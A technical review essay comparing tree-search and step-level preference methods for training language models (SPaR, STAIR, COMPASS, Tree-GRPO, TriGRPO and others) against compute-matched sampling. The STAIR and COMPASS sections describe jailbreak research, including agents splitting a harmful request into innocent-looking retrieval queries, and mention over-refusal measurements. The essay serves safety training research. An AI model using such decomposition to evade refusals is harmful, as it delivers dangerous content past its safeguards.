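*SPAR* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) argues that independent samples make poor pairs for teaching a model to follow instructions. Suppose a prompt asks for a story that ends with a given sentence. One sample might tell *Little Red Riding Hood* and end correctly, while another tells *Hansel and Gretel* and leaves the sentence out. The developer wants the model to learn about the ending, but the pair also favours one story over the other. If the model instead revises the failed story to add the missing sentence, the two answers differ in little else.

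The DPO loss shows why this could matter. An answer's log probability is a sum over its tokens, so the difference in implicit reward between the two answers is

$$m = \sum_t \ln\frac{p(y_{w,t})}{p_0(y_{w,t})} - \sum_t \ln\frac{p(y_{l,t})}{p_0(y_{l,t})}$$

where y_{w,t} and y_{l,t} are token t of the preferred and the rejected answer, and each probability is conditional on the prompt and the earlier tokens. If two answers share their first 580 tokens and differ in the last 20, the shared terms cancel exactly and training acts only on the ending. With two different 600-token stories, all 1,200 terms affect the update. If the change comes near the start, the later tokens may be identical but follow different text, so their terms cancel only approximately. In step-level pairs the cancellation is always exact, because both steps follow the same beginning.

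Irrelevant differences don't always do lasting harm. If some pairs favour wolves and others favour witches, the effects should largely average out, although the developer may need more pairs. The harm is greater when an irrelevant difference is correlated with success. If longer stories include the required ending more often, DPO will also teach the model to write longer stories.

### Refining failed answers with a tree search

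Cheng and colleagues' system, SPaR, uses an actor, which answers prompts, and a refiner, which judges and rewrites the answers. Both start from the same model, and for models under 10 billion parameters both first train on examples written by GPT-4o-mini. Each round then works as follows:

1. The actor writes several answers to each prompt. The refiner judges every answer five times and takes the majority verdict.
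2. Each failed answer becomes the root of a tree. The refiner writes several revisions of it and judges them too.
3. If no revision passes, the refiner revises the revisions, until one passes or the search has used up its budget of 15.
4. The actor trains with DPO on the original failed answer and the revision that passed. The refiner trains on its successful revisions and on the majority verdicts.

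Cheng and colleagues ran three rounds with 10,000 prompts each, and each round gave about 5,000 pairs.

A separate experiment tested the contrast argument with pairs constructed without any search. In one task, the model had to write a given letter a set number of times, in upper or lower case. The rejected answer was always in lower case. The correct answer was in lower case in the "refined" pairs and in upper case in the "interfering" pairs. With interfering pairs, the model quickly learned to write capitals but learned to count less well than with refined pairs. In the other task, the model had to start and end a story with given sentences. Refined pairs kept the same story in both answers, while interfering pairs used different stories. Training on the interfering pairs made the model less accurate than it had been before.

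This is good evidence that irrelevant differences can harm DPO. The letter task exaggerates the problem, because every preferred answer differs from the rejected one in the same irrelevant way. The story task is closer to real sampling. But the two kinds of pair differed much less in Cheng and colleagues' actual data, where the average text similarity was 0.90 for refined pairs and 0.85 for independently sampled ones.

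### How much the tree and the rewriting contributed

Cheng and colleagues ran the ablations on Llama 3 8B, removing one part of SPaR at a time. Strict prompt-level accuracy on IFEval counts a prompt only if the answer meets all its requirements, while instruction-level accuracy counts each requirement separately. FollowBench covers more subjective requirements such as style. The ablation scores in the table are the full system's scores minus the reported losses.

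| Version | IFEval, strict, prompts | IFEval, strict, instructions | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 73.4% | 80.6% | 66.8% |
| No refinement | 75.4% | 82.1% | 65.7% |
| Refinement without tree search | 76.0% | 82.9% | 67.1% |
| Full SPaR | 78.0% | 83.7% | 68.8% |

Removing the tree search lowered the score on strict IFEval prompts by 2.0 points, and removing all refinement lowered it by 2.6. Refinement without a tree was only 0.6 points better than no refinement, which suggests that the clearer contrast alone did little on this benchmark. IFEval has 541 prompts, so 2.0 points is about 11 prompts, and a single score has a standard error of about 1.8 points. Scores fell on all three measures, but none of the drops is large.

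Cheng and colleagues suggest that the version without tree search may have done worse because it had fewer pairs and lacked the difficult prompts that need several revisions. When they tested refinement on 200 failed answers, the refiner accepted 65.0 per cent of the results with one greedy revision per answer and 90.5 per cent with breadth-first tree search. At those rates, the version without tree search would have about 28 per cent fewer pairs. A developer could make up the shortfall by starting from more prompts, but the extra pairs would come mostly from easier ones.

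The same test compared ways of refining with an equal inference budget. GPT-4o accepted 79.0 per cent of revisions from the tree, 74.0 per cent from writing several independent revisions and keeping the best, and 71.0 per cent from revising one answer repeatedly. The five-point lead over independent revisions is ten answers out of 200, which could be chance. The refiner accepted more of the tree's revisions than GPT-4o did. By GPT-4o's standard, at least 13 per cent of the revisions the refiner accepted were still wrong, and they would count as preferred answers in training.

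Tree search had no clear lead over best-of-N in finding good answers at small budgets. When Cheng and colleagues used the trained model to answer benchmark prompts, best-of-N improved faster at first, and tree-search refinement overtook it only as the number of responses grew. The trees that produced the training data were small, with just 3.7 nodes expanded on average. The case for SPaR's pairs therefore depends mainly on the contrast within each pair and on how many prompts yield a pair.

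### The sampling control that SPaR lacks

SPaR's main baselines, Self-Rewarding and Meta-Rewarding, have the model judge its own independent samples and train on the resulting pairs. They reached 74.1 and 75.4 per cent on strict IFEval prompts, compared with 78.0 for SPaR. Cheng and colleagues kept the number of training examples nearly equal across methods but don't report matching generated tokens or judge calls.

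Judging probably used more tokens than writing. At 200 tokens per judgement, five judgements take 1,000 output tokens per answer, compared with the 600 tokens assumed earlier for writing the answer. The extra votes helped only slightly. On LLMBar, a test of judging whether answers follow instructions, five votes raised the refiner's accuracy from 68.0 to 68.5 per cent on ordinary examples and from 63.9 to 64.7 per cent on adversarial ones.

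On these assumptions, and without a cache, revising an answer and judging the revision takes 6,600 total tokens. Writing and judging a fresh answer takes 5,800, because the model doesn't have to read the failed draft and the criticism. If each expanded node holds one revision, an average tree of 3.7 nodes uses as many tokens as about 4.2 fresh answers. If each fresh answer had a 30 per cent chance of passing, 78 per cent of the prompts would yield at least one passing answer to pair with the failed one. The real chance may be lower, because the model has already failed on these prompts.

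A fair control would start from the same failed answers, use the same number of tokens and judge calls to generate and check fresh answers, and train on the same number of pairs. It could be run twice, pairing each failed answer first with a random passing answer and then with the passing answer most similar to it. If the similar pairs trained a model as good as SPaR's, developers could get the contrast by selection, without rewriting. Another version would use independent revisions of the failed answer, which keep the contrast but need no tree. Each version should also train a model on all the pairs it produces, because fixing the number of pairs would hide the advantage of a method that yields more pairs from the same budget.

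### Step-level pairs at comparable compute

Xie and colleagues came closest to such a control by comparing their tree search with a compute-matched sampling baseline. Both methods used DPO to train the same 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and sampled new pairs from the current model during training. The first two benchmarks test mathematics, and the others are multiple-choice questions on science and common knowledge.

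| Benchmark | Before preference training | Pairs of sampled answers | Step-level pairs from search | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 75.9% | 79.7% | 80.7% | +1.0 |
| MATH | 28.9% | 32.9% | 32.2% | −0.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 60.6% | 75.3% | 76.4% | +1.1 |
| AI2Science, middle school | 70.9% | 87.3% | 88.2% | +0.9 |
| SciQ | 80.8% | 87.6% | 88.5% | +0.9 |
| CommonSenseQA | 54.1% | 63.1% | 74.8% | +11.7 |

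On five of the six benchmarks, the methods were within about a point of each other. One point on GSM8K is about 13 questions, so a difference this small could easily be noise. The gain on CommonSenseQA is too large to be noise, but fine-tuning the model directly on the correct answers, without any written reasoning, was competitive at 79.3 per cent and took little compute. Xie and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning can introduce errors when the model lacks the necessary knowledge.

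The figures in the paper's abstract, 81.8 per cent on GSM8K and 34.7 per cent on MATH, come from a version of the search that also used reference solutions. Using the solutions raised the accuracy of the training signal from 81.2 to 97.9 per cent. The results don't include a sampling baseline that also used reference solutions, so these figures can't show an advantage of search over sampling.

Collecting the mathematics pairs took about two minutes per prompt, or roughly 30 A100 days for one pass over 24,000 prompts. Each tree yielded at most four pairs, so the rate was at most about 120 pairs per A100-hour. Training usually stopped improving after 30 per cent of the data, so a developer could save most of this compute by stopping early.

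Xie and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to sample pairs from the current model. DPO directly lowers the probability only of bad answers that appear in the data. Suppose the current model gives a certain bad answer 40 per cent of the time, but the older model that supplies the pairs gives it at most 0.1 per cent. The bad answer then has at least an 80 per cent chance of never appearing in 100 pairs for that prompt. Training could reach zero loss and still leave the bad answer at 40 per cent.

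Search with fresh pairs scored 76.4 per cent on ARC-Challenge, and search with pairs from the initial model scored 70.8. The model with fresh pairs also trained on more than twice as much of the data, so freshness may not explain the whole gap. Still, the gap is five times as large as the difference between search and sampling on the same benchmark.

### Searching for safer reasoning

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied tree search to safety in *STAIR*. They argue that models trained to refuse immediately remain vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request. Their system, STAIR, trains a model to reason step by step about possible harm before it answers or refuses. Training starts with supervised fine-tuning on nearly 20,000 examples that GPT-4o wrote and continues with three rounds of tree search and DPO.

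A search for safe answers needs a reward that combines safety and helpfulness. The model rates its own final answers for both, and the program scales the ratings to values between −1 and 1. With S for safety and H for helpfulness, the reward is

$$R = S\cdot H + 2S = S\,(H+2)$$

H + 2 always lies between 1 and 3, so the reward is positive for safe answers and negative for unsafe ones. A safe answer gets 3 if it is helpful and 1 if it is useless. An unsafe answer gets −1 if it is useless and −3 if it gives the attacker detailed help. Helpfulness therefore raises the reward of a safe answer and lowers that of an unsafe one.

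Each node of the tree is one reasoning step, and each expansion adds four possible next steps. After the search, the program pairs steps that share a parent if their average rewards differ by more than one threshold and the better step's average reward exceeds a second threshold. A single tree can provide several pairs. The thresholds are set to give a certain amount of data.

Llama 3.1 8B's score on StrongReject, which rates resistance to harmful requests, rose from 0.41 to 0.88 on two kinds of jailbreak. The supervised stage alone raised it to 0.65, so GPT-4o's demonstrations account for about half the gain. With Qwen2 7B, they account for about three quarters. Helpfulness also improved, with the Llama model's win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction following, rising from 25.6 to 38.7 per cent.

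The evaluation provides less evidence about needless refusals. Zhang and colleagues used only the harmful prompts from XSTest, a benchmark that also contains harmless prompts that look dangerous. They attribute another method's low score on InfoFlow, a privacy test, to over-refusal. STAIR's score on the same test fell from 0.80 after the first round to 0.74 after the third.

STAIR runs 200 search iterations per prompt and then completes an answer from every node it hasn't visited. Over three rounds with 10,000, 11,000 and 12,000 prompts, the search takes about 6.6 million iterations. Sampling five answers to each prompt would take 165,000 completions. The ratio of 40 overstates the difference in tokens, since a completion from deep in the tree is shorter than a full answer. Zhang and colleagues don't report the tokens or hours spent on generation.

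None of the baselines matched STAIR's compute. Self-Rewarding, the baseline that also used the model's own samples, scored 0.46 on StrongReject, but it lacked STAIR's training in step-by-step reasoning. A fairer baseline would start from STAIR's model after the supervised stage, sample a comparable number of complete answers and rate them with the same reward.

One ablation did hold generation compute equal, because all its training data came from the same first-round trees. The number of training examples was also the same.

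| Training data from the trees | StrongReject | XSTest refusals | GSM8K | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (after the supervised stage) | 0.654 | 85.5% | 86.1% | 31.2% |
| Full answers as demonstrations | 0.622 | 87.0% | 85.3% | 28.1% |
| Pairs of full answers | 0.666 | 92.5% | 86.5% | 32.9% |
| Pairs of single steps | 0.696 | 94.0% | 86.8% | 34.5% |

Using the searched answers as demonstrations made the model worse on three of the four benchmarks, whereas pairs from the same trees improved it on all four. This supports the idea that the benefit comes from the contrast within pairs rather than from the answers themselves. Step-level pairs did better than full-answer pairs, as expected from the cancellation argument. But the differences are small, and the table includes no independently sampled pairs, so sampling might have produced full-answer pairs of the same quality with much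 less compute.

Spreading the search over several rounds mattered more than the type of pair. When Zhang and colleagues generated data from all the prompts in a single round, the model scored 0.73 on StrongReject. With three rounds, it scored 0.88. Both versions used the same prompts for search, so their search budgets should have been similar.

The experiments also tested search to find safer answers at inference time. A process reward model, trained on data from the trees, guided either best-of-N sampling or beam search, and the experiments measured compute by the number of steps generated. Both methods raised the StrongReject score by about 0.06, so beam search had no obvious advantage over best-of-N in finding safe answers, even with a scorer trained for this task.

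### Searching for an agent's mistakes

Researchers can also use search to look for the rejected half of a pair. In *COMPASS*, Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained agents that retrieve documents before they answer. Such an agent may split a harmful request into several innocent-looking queries and combine the results into an answer that the underlying model would have refused to write.

COMPASS uses Monte Carlo tree search to find sequences of actions that lead the agent to a harmful answer. It estimates an action's value by having a larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, judge how far the action advances the attack and how well it hides its purpose, instead of running the agent to the end. COMPASS then finds the first risky action in each successful attack, and the agent's base model writes a safer replacement. The two actions form a step-level pair. COMPASS also makes pairs from later risky actions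 and from the final harmful answer.

Shen and colleagues compared guided search with unguided rollouts, in which the agent ran without a tree. Both versions used the same method for writing replacements and the same scale of DPO training. With Qwen2.5 7B, the average share of harmful answers on three sets of attacks was 18.0 per cent after guided search and 28.1 per cent after unguided rollouts. This gap is much larger than the gaps between search and sampling on most of Xie and colleagues' benchmarks. A likely reason is that risky intermediate steps are rare, so unguided rollouts seldom reach the ones that would teach the agent most.

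Collecting the data took 15.7 GPU-hours with COMPASS and 23.8 with standard tree search. These figures probably leave out most of the computation by the scoring model, DeepSeek-V3.2, because the program called it through an API. Including it could narrow or reverse COMPASS's advantage. Total training took 22.2 GPU-hours with COMPASS and 174.6 with Safesearch, a reinforcement learning method. GPT-4o-mini judged 20.0 per cent of Safesearch's answers harmful. Two other judges gave COMPASS higher harmfulness rates than GPT-4o-mini did, 24.9 and 27.8 per cent, but still ranked it ahead of Safesearch.

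### Cheaper ways to make a pair

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, start from a common open recipe for DPO. The policy model samples five answers per prompt, a reward model scores them, and the best and worst form a pair. With 600-token answers, the policy model writes 3,000 tokens per prompt, and the reward model reads about 4,000 and writes none. The search methods use far more elaborate procedures:

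| Method | Generation per prompt | Judging | Sampling baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common DPO recipe | 5 answers | One reward-model score per answer | – |
| SPaR | Several answers, then 3.7 expanded nodes per tree | Five written verdicts per answer | Equal number of training examples |
| Xie and colleagues | 5 search iterations at each of up to 4 steps | Policy model and answer check | Comparable compute |
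| STAIR | 200 search iterations | Policy model rates its own answers | No equal-compute baseline |
| COMPASS | 48 simulations | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Equal scale of training |

A compute-matched baseline for STAIR might sample a hundred or more answers per prompt, and with that many samples, it matters which answers are paired. Xiao and colleagues increased the number of samples from 5 to 200 for four models based on Llama 3 and Mistral. When they paired the best answer with the worst, performance on AlpacaEval fluctuated or eventually declined. A poor pairing rule could therefore make a large sampling baseline look worse than a small one, and make search look better than it is.

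To find a better rule, they selected seven answers from each set of 200: the best, the worst, and those closest to the mean score μ and to one and two standard deviations σ on either side of it. They trained separate models on each of the 21 possible pairings, 84 models in all. The best results came from pairing either the best answer or one near μ + 2σ, as the preferred answer, with a rejected answer near μ − 2σ. With Llama 3 8B Instruct, pairing μ + 2σ with μ − 2σ gave a length-corrected win rate of 48.2 per cent, about three points higher than pairing best with worst. The change requires no additional sampling.

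Pairing best with worst gave the lowest training loss but not the best model, which Xiao and colleagues take as a sign of overfitting. Pairs with a small difference in score also did badly, with only 34.6 per cent when the preferred answer was near μ + 2σ and the rejected one near μ + σ. This doesn't contradict the case for SPaR's pairs, in which the two answers are worded similarly but only one follows the instruction. But it does mean developers should be careful about filtering refined pairs by reward difference, because correcting one sentence might barely change a general reward model's score.

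For practical use, Xiao and colleagues pair the best of all n answers with the worst of five random ones. With this rule, larger samples improved the models up to a point. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for μ − 2σ, but if scores follow a normal distribution, it averages only 1.2σ below the mean, while the worst of 200 averages 2.7σ below. The best answer improves slowly, from an average of 1.2σ above the mean with 5 samples to 1.9σ with 20 and 2.7σ with 200. Going from 5 to 200 samples takes 40 times as much compute for generation, and a developer might get more from using that compute on new prompts.

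*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng et al., 2025) suggests that even the five samples and the reward model may be unnecessary. Geng and colleagues paired answers from a 3-billion-parameter model with answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter one, and labeled the larger model's answer as preferred. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs matched Tülu 3, an open model whose developers had used much stronger supervision, including GPT-4o. At 2P FLOPs per token, generating one answer from each small model takes about a ninth of the compute of generating five answers from an 8-billion-parameter model.

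Unlike in SPaR's pairs, the two answers here can differ in every sentence, and neither comes from the model in training. A consistent difference in quality across many pairs can apparently be enough to train on, even when each pair is noisy. Safety data may need more care, because model size is a poor guide to which answer is safer. If a small model gives a clumsy but complete answer to a dangerous request and an even smaller one fails to understand it, the rule of preferring the larger model's answer would select the dangerous one.

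## Tree-structured rollouts in reinforcement learning

Unlike training on a fixed preference dataset, reinforcement learning uses compute to generate new rollouts throughout training. *Selective Rollout* (2026) reports that generating them took about 95 per cent of the running time for training agents on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text environment.

A common training method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt, the model generates a group of independent rollouts, and rollout i gets the advantage

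$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{s_R}$$

where R_i is its final reward, and R̄ and s_R are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes every token of a rollout more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. If two of eight rollouts succeed, each success gets about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt teaches the model nothing.

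GRPO gives all tokens in a rollout the same advantage, so it penalises a good search query if the agent later misreads the result. A tree of rollouts can assess the two steps separately because several endings share the same beginning. If some succeed and others fail, the cause lies after the branch. The program can give each step the average advantage of the endings that follow it, which turns final rewards into step-level signals without a process reward model.

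### What a branch costs

Let a complete rollout cost B. The program generates M complete rollouts, called roots, picks N points on each, and generates one new continuation from every point. If a point lies a fraction u of the way along its root, the continuation costs (1 − u)B. If u is uniform between 0 and 1, the average is B/2, so the expected cost of the whole set is

$$MB + MN\cdot\frac{B}{2} = MB\left(1+\frac{N}{2}\right)$$

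and the number of endings is M(N + 1). With 4 roots and 2 branch points on each, the cost is 4B + 8 × B/2 = 8B, the same as for 8 independent rollouts, but the tree has 12 endings.

With N branches per root, tree-structured sampling produces 2(N + 1)/(N + 2) endings for every rollout's worth of tokens. This ratio is 1.5 with two branches and 1.75 with six, and it never reaches 2. The extra endings are also less useful than independent ones because branches of the same root are correlated.

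*Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ji, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gives a version of this calculation for its system, Tree-GRPO. The printed formula lacks the factor M in the second term, but the budgets in the experiments include it.

The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- Branch points are uniform along the path. If they lie a fifth of the way along on average, the tree with 4 roots and 2 branches each costs 10.4 rollouts instead of 8. If they lie four fifths of the way along, it costs 5.6.
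- A continuation is about as long as the text it replaces. If continuations run twice as long, for instance because the agent gets lost, the tree costs 12 rollouts.
- The server has a prefix cache. Without one, each continuation processes as many tokens as a complete rollout, and the tree again costs 12. The extra cost is smaller in money. If output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, the tree costs 8.8.
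- The program can restore the environment to its state at the branch point. Otherwise it has to repeat the earlier tool calls, even if the model's own computation is in a cache.

The formula also leaves out the model update. If a program trains on all 12 endings as separate sequences, it processes 50 per cent more sequences than it would with 8 rollouts. It can avoid this by processing each shared step only once.

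### Tree-GRPO at equal token budgets

Ji and colleagues trained agents to answer questions with a search engine. Each node of their tree is one complete step, consisting of a thought, an action and the result. The table gives average accuracy with Qwen2.5 3B. For each budget, it uses the tree that did best on multi-hop questions, which need several linked facts, while single-hop questions need only one.

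| Budget, in complete rollouts | Endings in the tree | Multi-hop: independent | Multi-hop: tree | Single-hop: independent | Single-hop: tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 14.9% | 31.6% | 46.5% | 49.7% |
| 4 | 6 | 31.8% | 36.8% | 48.1% | 50.0% |
| 8 | 14 | 31.4% | 36.4% | 50.0% | 50.4% |
| 16 | 24 | 33.9% | 37.3% | 51.2% | 51.2% |

A tree with 6 endings did better on multi-hop questions than 16 independent rollouts, so the number of endings can't explain the whole advantage. This result supports the paper's claim that Tree-GRPO needs only a quarter of the budget, although the baseline gained little from using more than four rollouts. On single-hop questions, the advantage disappeared as the budget grew. Most of these questions take one search and one answer, which leaves little room for useful branching.

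With larger models, the tree method's multi-hop gain over GRPO was 1.4 points at 7 billion parameters and 3.5 at 14 billion. At 14 billion, however, GSPO, a GRPO variant that also uses independent rollouts, came within 1.1 points of the tree method.

The budgets are also less equal than they look. By the end of training, Tree-GRPO's agents averaged 3.0 tool calls per multi-hop question, compared with 2.4 for agents trained on independent rollouts. Complete rollouts had therefore become longer with Tree-GRPO, so the same number of rollouts no longer meant the same number of tokens.

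### More endings or better credit

Ji and colleagues also trained on trees with GRPO's ordinary advantages, which compare each ending with all the others for the same prompt. With a budget of four rollouts, training this way raised multi-hop accuracy from 31.8 to 33.8 per cent. Adding a second advantage, which compares each ending only with others from the same tree, raised it to 36.8. With a budget of eight, the figures were 31.4, 33.4 and 36.4. At both budgets, about two points came from sampling with a tree and three from better credit assignment.

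The second advantage works much like step-level preference pairs. Its values sum to zero within each tree, so they nearly cancel on a beginning that all the endings share, and training acts mainly on what follows. Ji and colleagues prove that, when each continuation either succeeds or fails, the gradient has the same form as step-level DPO's but a different weight. The within-tree comparison was unreliable on its own, because training collapsed with three endings per tree but worked with seven.

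The effects of sampling and credit aren't completely separate. A step shared by several endings receives all their advantages, so even the ordinary version gives some step-level credit. The two points attributed to sampling probably include some of this effect.

### Equal endings, equal tokens and equal time

Papers on tree rollouts compare methods at equal numbers of endings, equal numbers of generated tokens, or equal training time. Ji and colleagues' multi-hop results show how much the choice matters. The table compares two trees, each expected to use as much compute as eight rollouts, with different numbers of independent rollouts. The baseline for equal endings is interpolated between the paper's results for 8 and 16 rollouts.

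| What is equal | Independent rollouts | Lead of 4 roots with 2 branches each | Lead of 2 roots with 6 branches each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated tokens | 8 | 3.7 points | 5.0 points |
| Endings | 12 or 14 | 2.4 points | 3.1 points |
| Time, if the tree takes twice as long | 16 | 1.2 points | 2.5 points |

The last row is an illustration, not a measurement. A branch can't start until its root has been generated, and a branch that starts near the beginning can take as long as a complete rollout. On hardware with spare capacity, generating a tree could therefore take up to about twice as long as generating independent rollouts in parallel. A busy server would fill much of the wait with other prompts. A developer could also use the spare time for more updates instead of more rollouts, so 16 rollouts may not be the strongest baseline. The baseline's score fell by 0.4 points when its budget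 rose from four to eight, so a lead of about a point may be noise.

### TreeAdv and the number of roots

*TreeAdv* (Cao, Ruan and colleagues, January 2026) compared trees with independent rollouts by training Qwen3 models on 10,000 mathematics problems, with 16 endings per problem for both methods. TreeAdv branches where the model is most uncertain about its next token, and gives each token the average advantage of all the endings that contain it. With four trees per problem, its average score over ten benchmarks was 0.3 to 3.1 points higher than that of GRPO or GSPO in all 12 comparisons.

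Comparing methods at an equal number of endings usually gives the independent baseline more tokens. If branch points were uniform, 16 endings would take the equivalent of 10 full rollouts from four roots, or 8.5 from one root, compared with 16 for the baseline. TreeAdv's branch points are not uniform, so its actual saving may be quite different. The token counts in the paper's main results don't show this saving, because they measure the length of the trained model's answers, not the compute used in training.

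Some gains are also less impressive than they look. TreeAdv beat GRPO on one 4-billion-parameter model, but both methods lowered the model's average score, from 57.5 per cent to 56.7 with TreeAdv and 55.8 with GRPO. The largest gain, 3.1 points, is measured against a baseline whose results match those of another method, DAPO, in every column, so one of the two rows may be a copying error. Cao and colleagues also used the test benchmarks to pick each method's best checkpoint, which makes small differences less reliable.

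The best number of roots depended on the model. With an instruction-tuned 8-billion-parameter model, one tree of 16 endings did best. With the base model, four trees did best, while a single tree stopped improving early. Cao and colleagues argue that a base model needs more varied beginnings, while an instruction-tuned model benefits more from precise comparisons between endings. Four trees also used the most tokens on the base model, so part of their advantage may come from a larger budget.

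Experiments at equal expected token use don't show whether more roots or more branches per root is generally better. In Ji and colleagues' experiment, two roots with six branches each beat four roots with two. *TRACE* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,024 roots with two branches each against 512 roots with six, and the larger number of roots was very slightly better, with 49.5 per cent accuracy against 49.4. Its method uses a small predictor to choose prompts and branch points likely to produce both successes and failures. This raised accuracy from 49.5 to 50.6 per cent, so where the program branched mattered more than the number of roots.

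### TreeOPSD and the model update

In October 2026, Zou, Wang and colleagues introduced TreeOPSD in *Tree-Aware Posterior Distillation for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. It combines tree rollouts with a different way of updating the model. They used each batch of rollouts for four successive updates. The first update changes the model, but ordinary training keeps pushing each step's probability in its original direction. TreeOPSD instead sets a target for how much more or less probable each step should become. The push weakens as the model approaches the target and reverses if the model overshoots.

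The experiments have enough controls to separate the effect of the tree from the effect of the update. All four versions below use a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and the same expected number of tokens. Answering the deep research questions takes long sequences of searches.

| Rollouts | Update | Multi-hop questions | Deep research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 independent | GRPO | 43.37% | 12.18% |
| 8 independent | TreeOPSD | 43.66% | 11.28% |
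| 4 roots with 2 branches each | Ordinary, with step-level credit | 43.40% | 13.07% |
| 4 roots with 2 branches each | TreeOPSD | 44.13% | 15.45% |

Trees with step-level credit and the ordinary update beat GRPO by 0.03 points on multi-hop questions and 0.89 on deep research. The new update did slightly worse than GRPO on deep research without branches, but with the tree it gained 3.27 points. Most of TreeOPSD's advantage on deep research therefore depends on the combination, and comparing only TreeOPSD with GRPO would overstate the tree's contribution. Across five training seeds, the standard deviation of the deep research scores was below 0.4 points for both GRPO and TreeOPSD, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

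The multi-hop results also differ sharply from those of Ji and colleagues, who found a five-point gain at the same nominal budget of eight rollouts. The models, credit rules and training settings all differed, so the gain from tree rollouts doesn't transfer reliably between setups.

### TriGRPO and tokens up to the best result

*Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) presents TriGRPO, a system that branches at random and also uses stored successful attempts at the same task to choose branches. If another attempt reaches a state that a successful one passed through, but is about to act differently, TriGRPO creates a branch with the successful attempt's action and lets the model continue from there. This requires an environment that can be reset to an exact state.

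TriGRPO uses two kinds of credit in addition to GRPO's. Branch credit is the difference in reward between a new branch and the attempt it came from. History credit compares a rollout with the average of earlier rewards on the same or similar tasks, so the model can learn even when every rollout in a group fails. The table gives success rates on ALFWorld with Qwen2.5 3B.

| Method | Success rate | Tokens up to the best result |
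|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 72.9% | 0.403 billion |
| Tree-GRPO | 77.3% | 0.501 billion |
| Independent rollouts with step-level and history credit | 89.5% | 0.459 billion |
| TriGRPO without branch credit | 89.8% | 0.294 billion |
| TriGRPO without history credit | 81.9% | 0.249 billion |
| Full TriGRPO | 93.8% | 0.338 billion |

TriGRPO's variants used 0.249 to 0.338 billion tokens, compared with 0.403 billion for GRPO. These counts include only tokens used up to the checkpoint with the highest success rate, although every run continued for 150 updates. A low count can mean that each update used fewer tokens, or only that the run peaked early. The variant that used the fewest tokens was also the least accurate of the three. A developer can't know in advance when a run will peak, and would have to spend compute on later updates to find out.

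The tree structure alone didn't save tokens. Tree-GRPO, which branches at random, used 24 per cent more tokens than GRPO before reaching its best result. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it used 31 per cent more and scored 77.3 per cent, compared with 77.6 for GRPO.

Better credit assignment explains most of the gain in accuracy. Independent rollouts with step-level and history credit came within 0.3 points of TriGRPO without branch credit, but used 56 per cent more tokens. This suggests that guided branching mainly reduced the tokens needed to reach a similar result. Adding branch credit raised TriGRPO's success rate by another 4.0 points, or about five of the 128 test tasks. Zhao and colleagues average over three seeds, but in each run they take the highest of 31 evaluations on those same tasks, which inflates the scores of all methods.

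An ablation of TriGRPO raises doubts about averaging rewards over shared beginnings, as TreeAdv and TreeOPSD do. When Zhao and colleagues added this kind of credit to TriGRPO, success fell from 93.8 to 88.3 per cent. Success was similar, at 87.5 per cent, when they assigned the same credits to random beginnings, so in this setting the averages seem to have carried little useful information about the shared steps. Some branches in TriGRPO start with an action known to have succeeded, so the result may not apply to trees with random branches.

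### What the clock adds

*Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026) found that tree methods generally took longer than independent rollouts for the same number of generated tokens, because branches had to wait for their roots. Branching also slowed generation in *BranPO* (2026), but the method trained on fewer examples, which shortened model updates enough to largely offset the delay. Its total time over the first five updates was similar to that of GRPO and Tree-GRPO.

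A developer can also get tree-based credit without generating branches. *Reason in Chains, Learn in Trees* (2026) merges similar steps from independent rollouts into a tree afterwards. This loses the token savings from shared beginnings, and the extra processing increased training time on ALFWorld by 22 per cent, from 1.88 to 2.30 hours.

Zou and colleagues made the most direct comparison at equal training time in their work on TreeOPSD. They plotted a 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus, a deep research benchmark, against hours of training, and cut TreeOPSD off at GRPO's total time. Accuracy remained higher with TreeOPSD than with GRPO. This is good evidence that waiting for branches doesn't always cancel the benefit, but it covers only one model and one benchmark, and the gain includes the effect of the new update.

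### Rewards for open-ended behaviour

These experiments train models to search, use tools, complete simulated household tasks or solve mathematics problems, and in nearly all of them a program can check the result. Developers usually need a judge to assess honesty, sound advice or appropriate refusals, and a tree has more endings to judge. Suppose judging one ending takes as much compute as generating a complete rollout, which is roughly in line with the equal hardware shares that Liu and colleagues used for their policy model and judge. Eight independent rollouts then take 16 units of compute, while the tree with 12 endings takes 20. The fair baseline is therefore 10 independent rollouts, which reduces the tree's advantage in endings from 50 to 20 per cent.

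Judging errors are also a greater problem for step-level credit. If a judge scores one ending higher because of its wording, the program will attribute the difference in reward to the steps after the branch, even if both endings are equally safe.

Tree rollouts could be useful for alignment when one identifiable step causes the harm. An agent might read a private file for a legitimate reason and then either email it to a stranger or ask for permission. Branching just after the agent reads the file would let training penalize the email and not the reading. An experiment could test this by training one model on tree rollouts and another on independent rollouts, with equal compute for generation and judging, then measuring harmful actions and needless refusals on new tasks.
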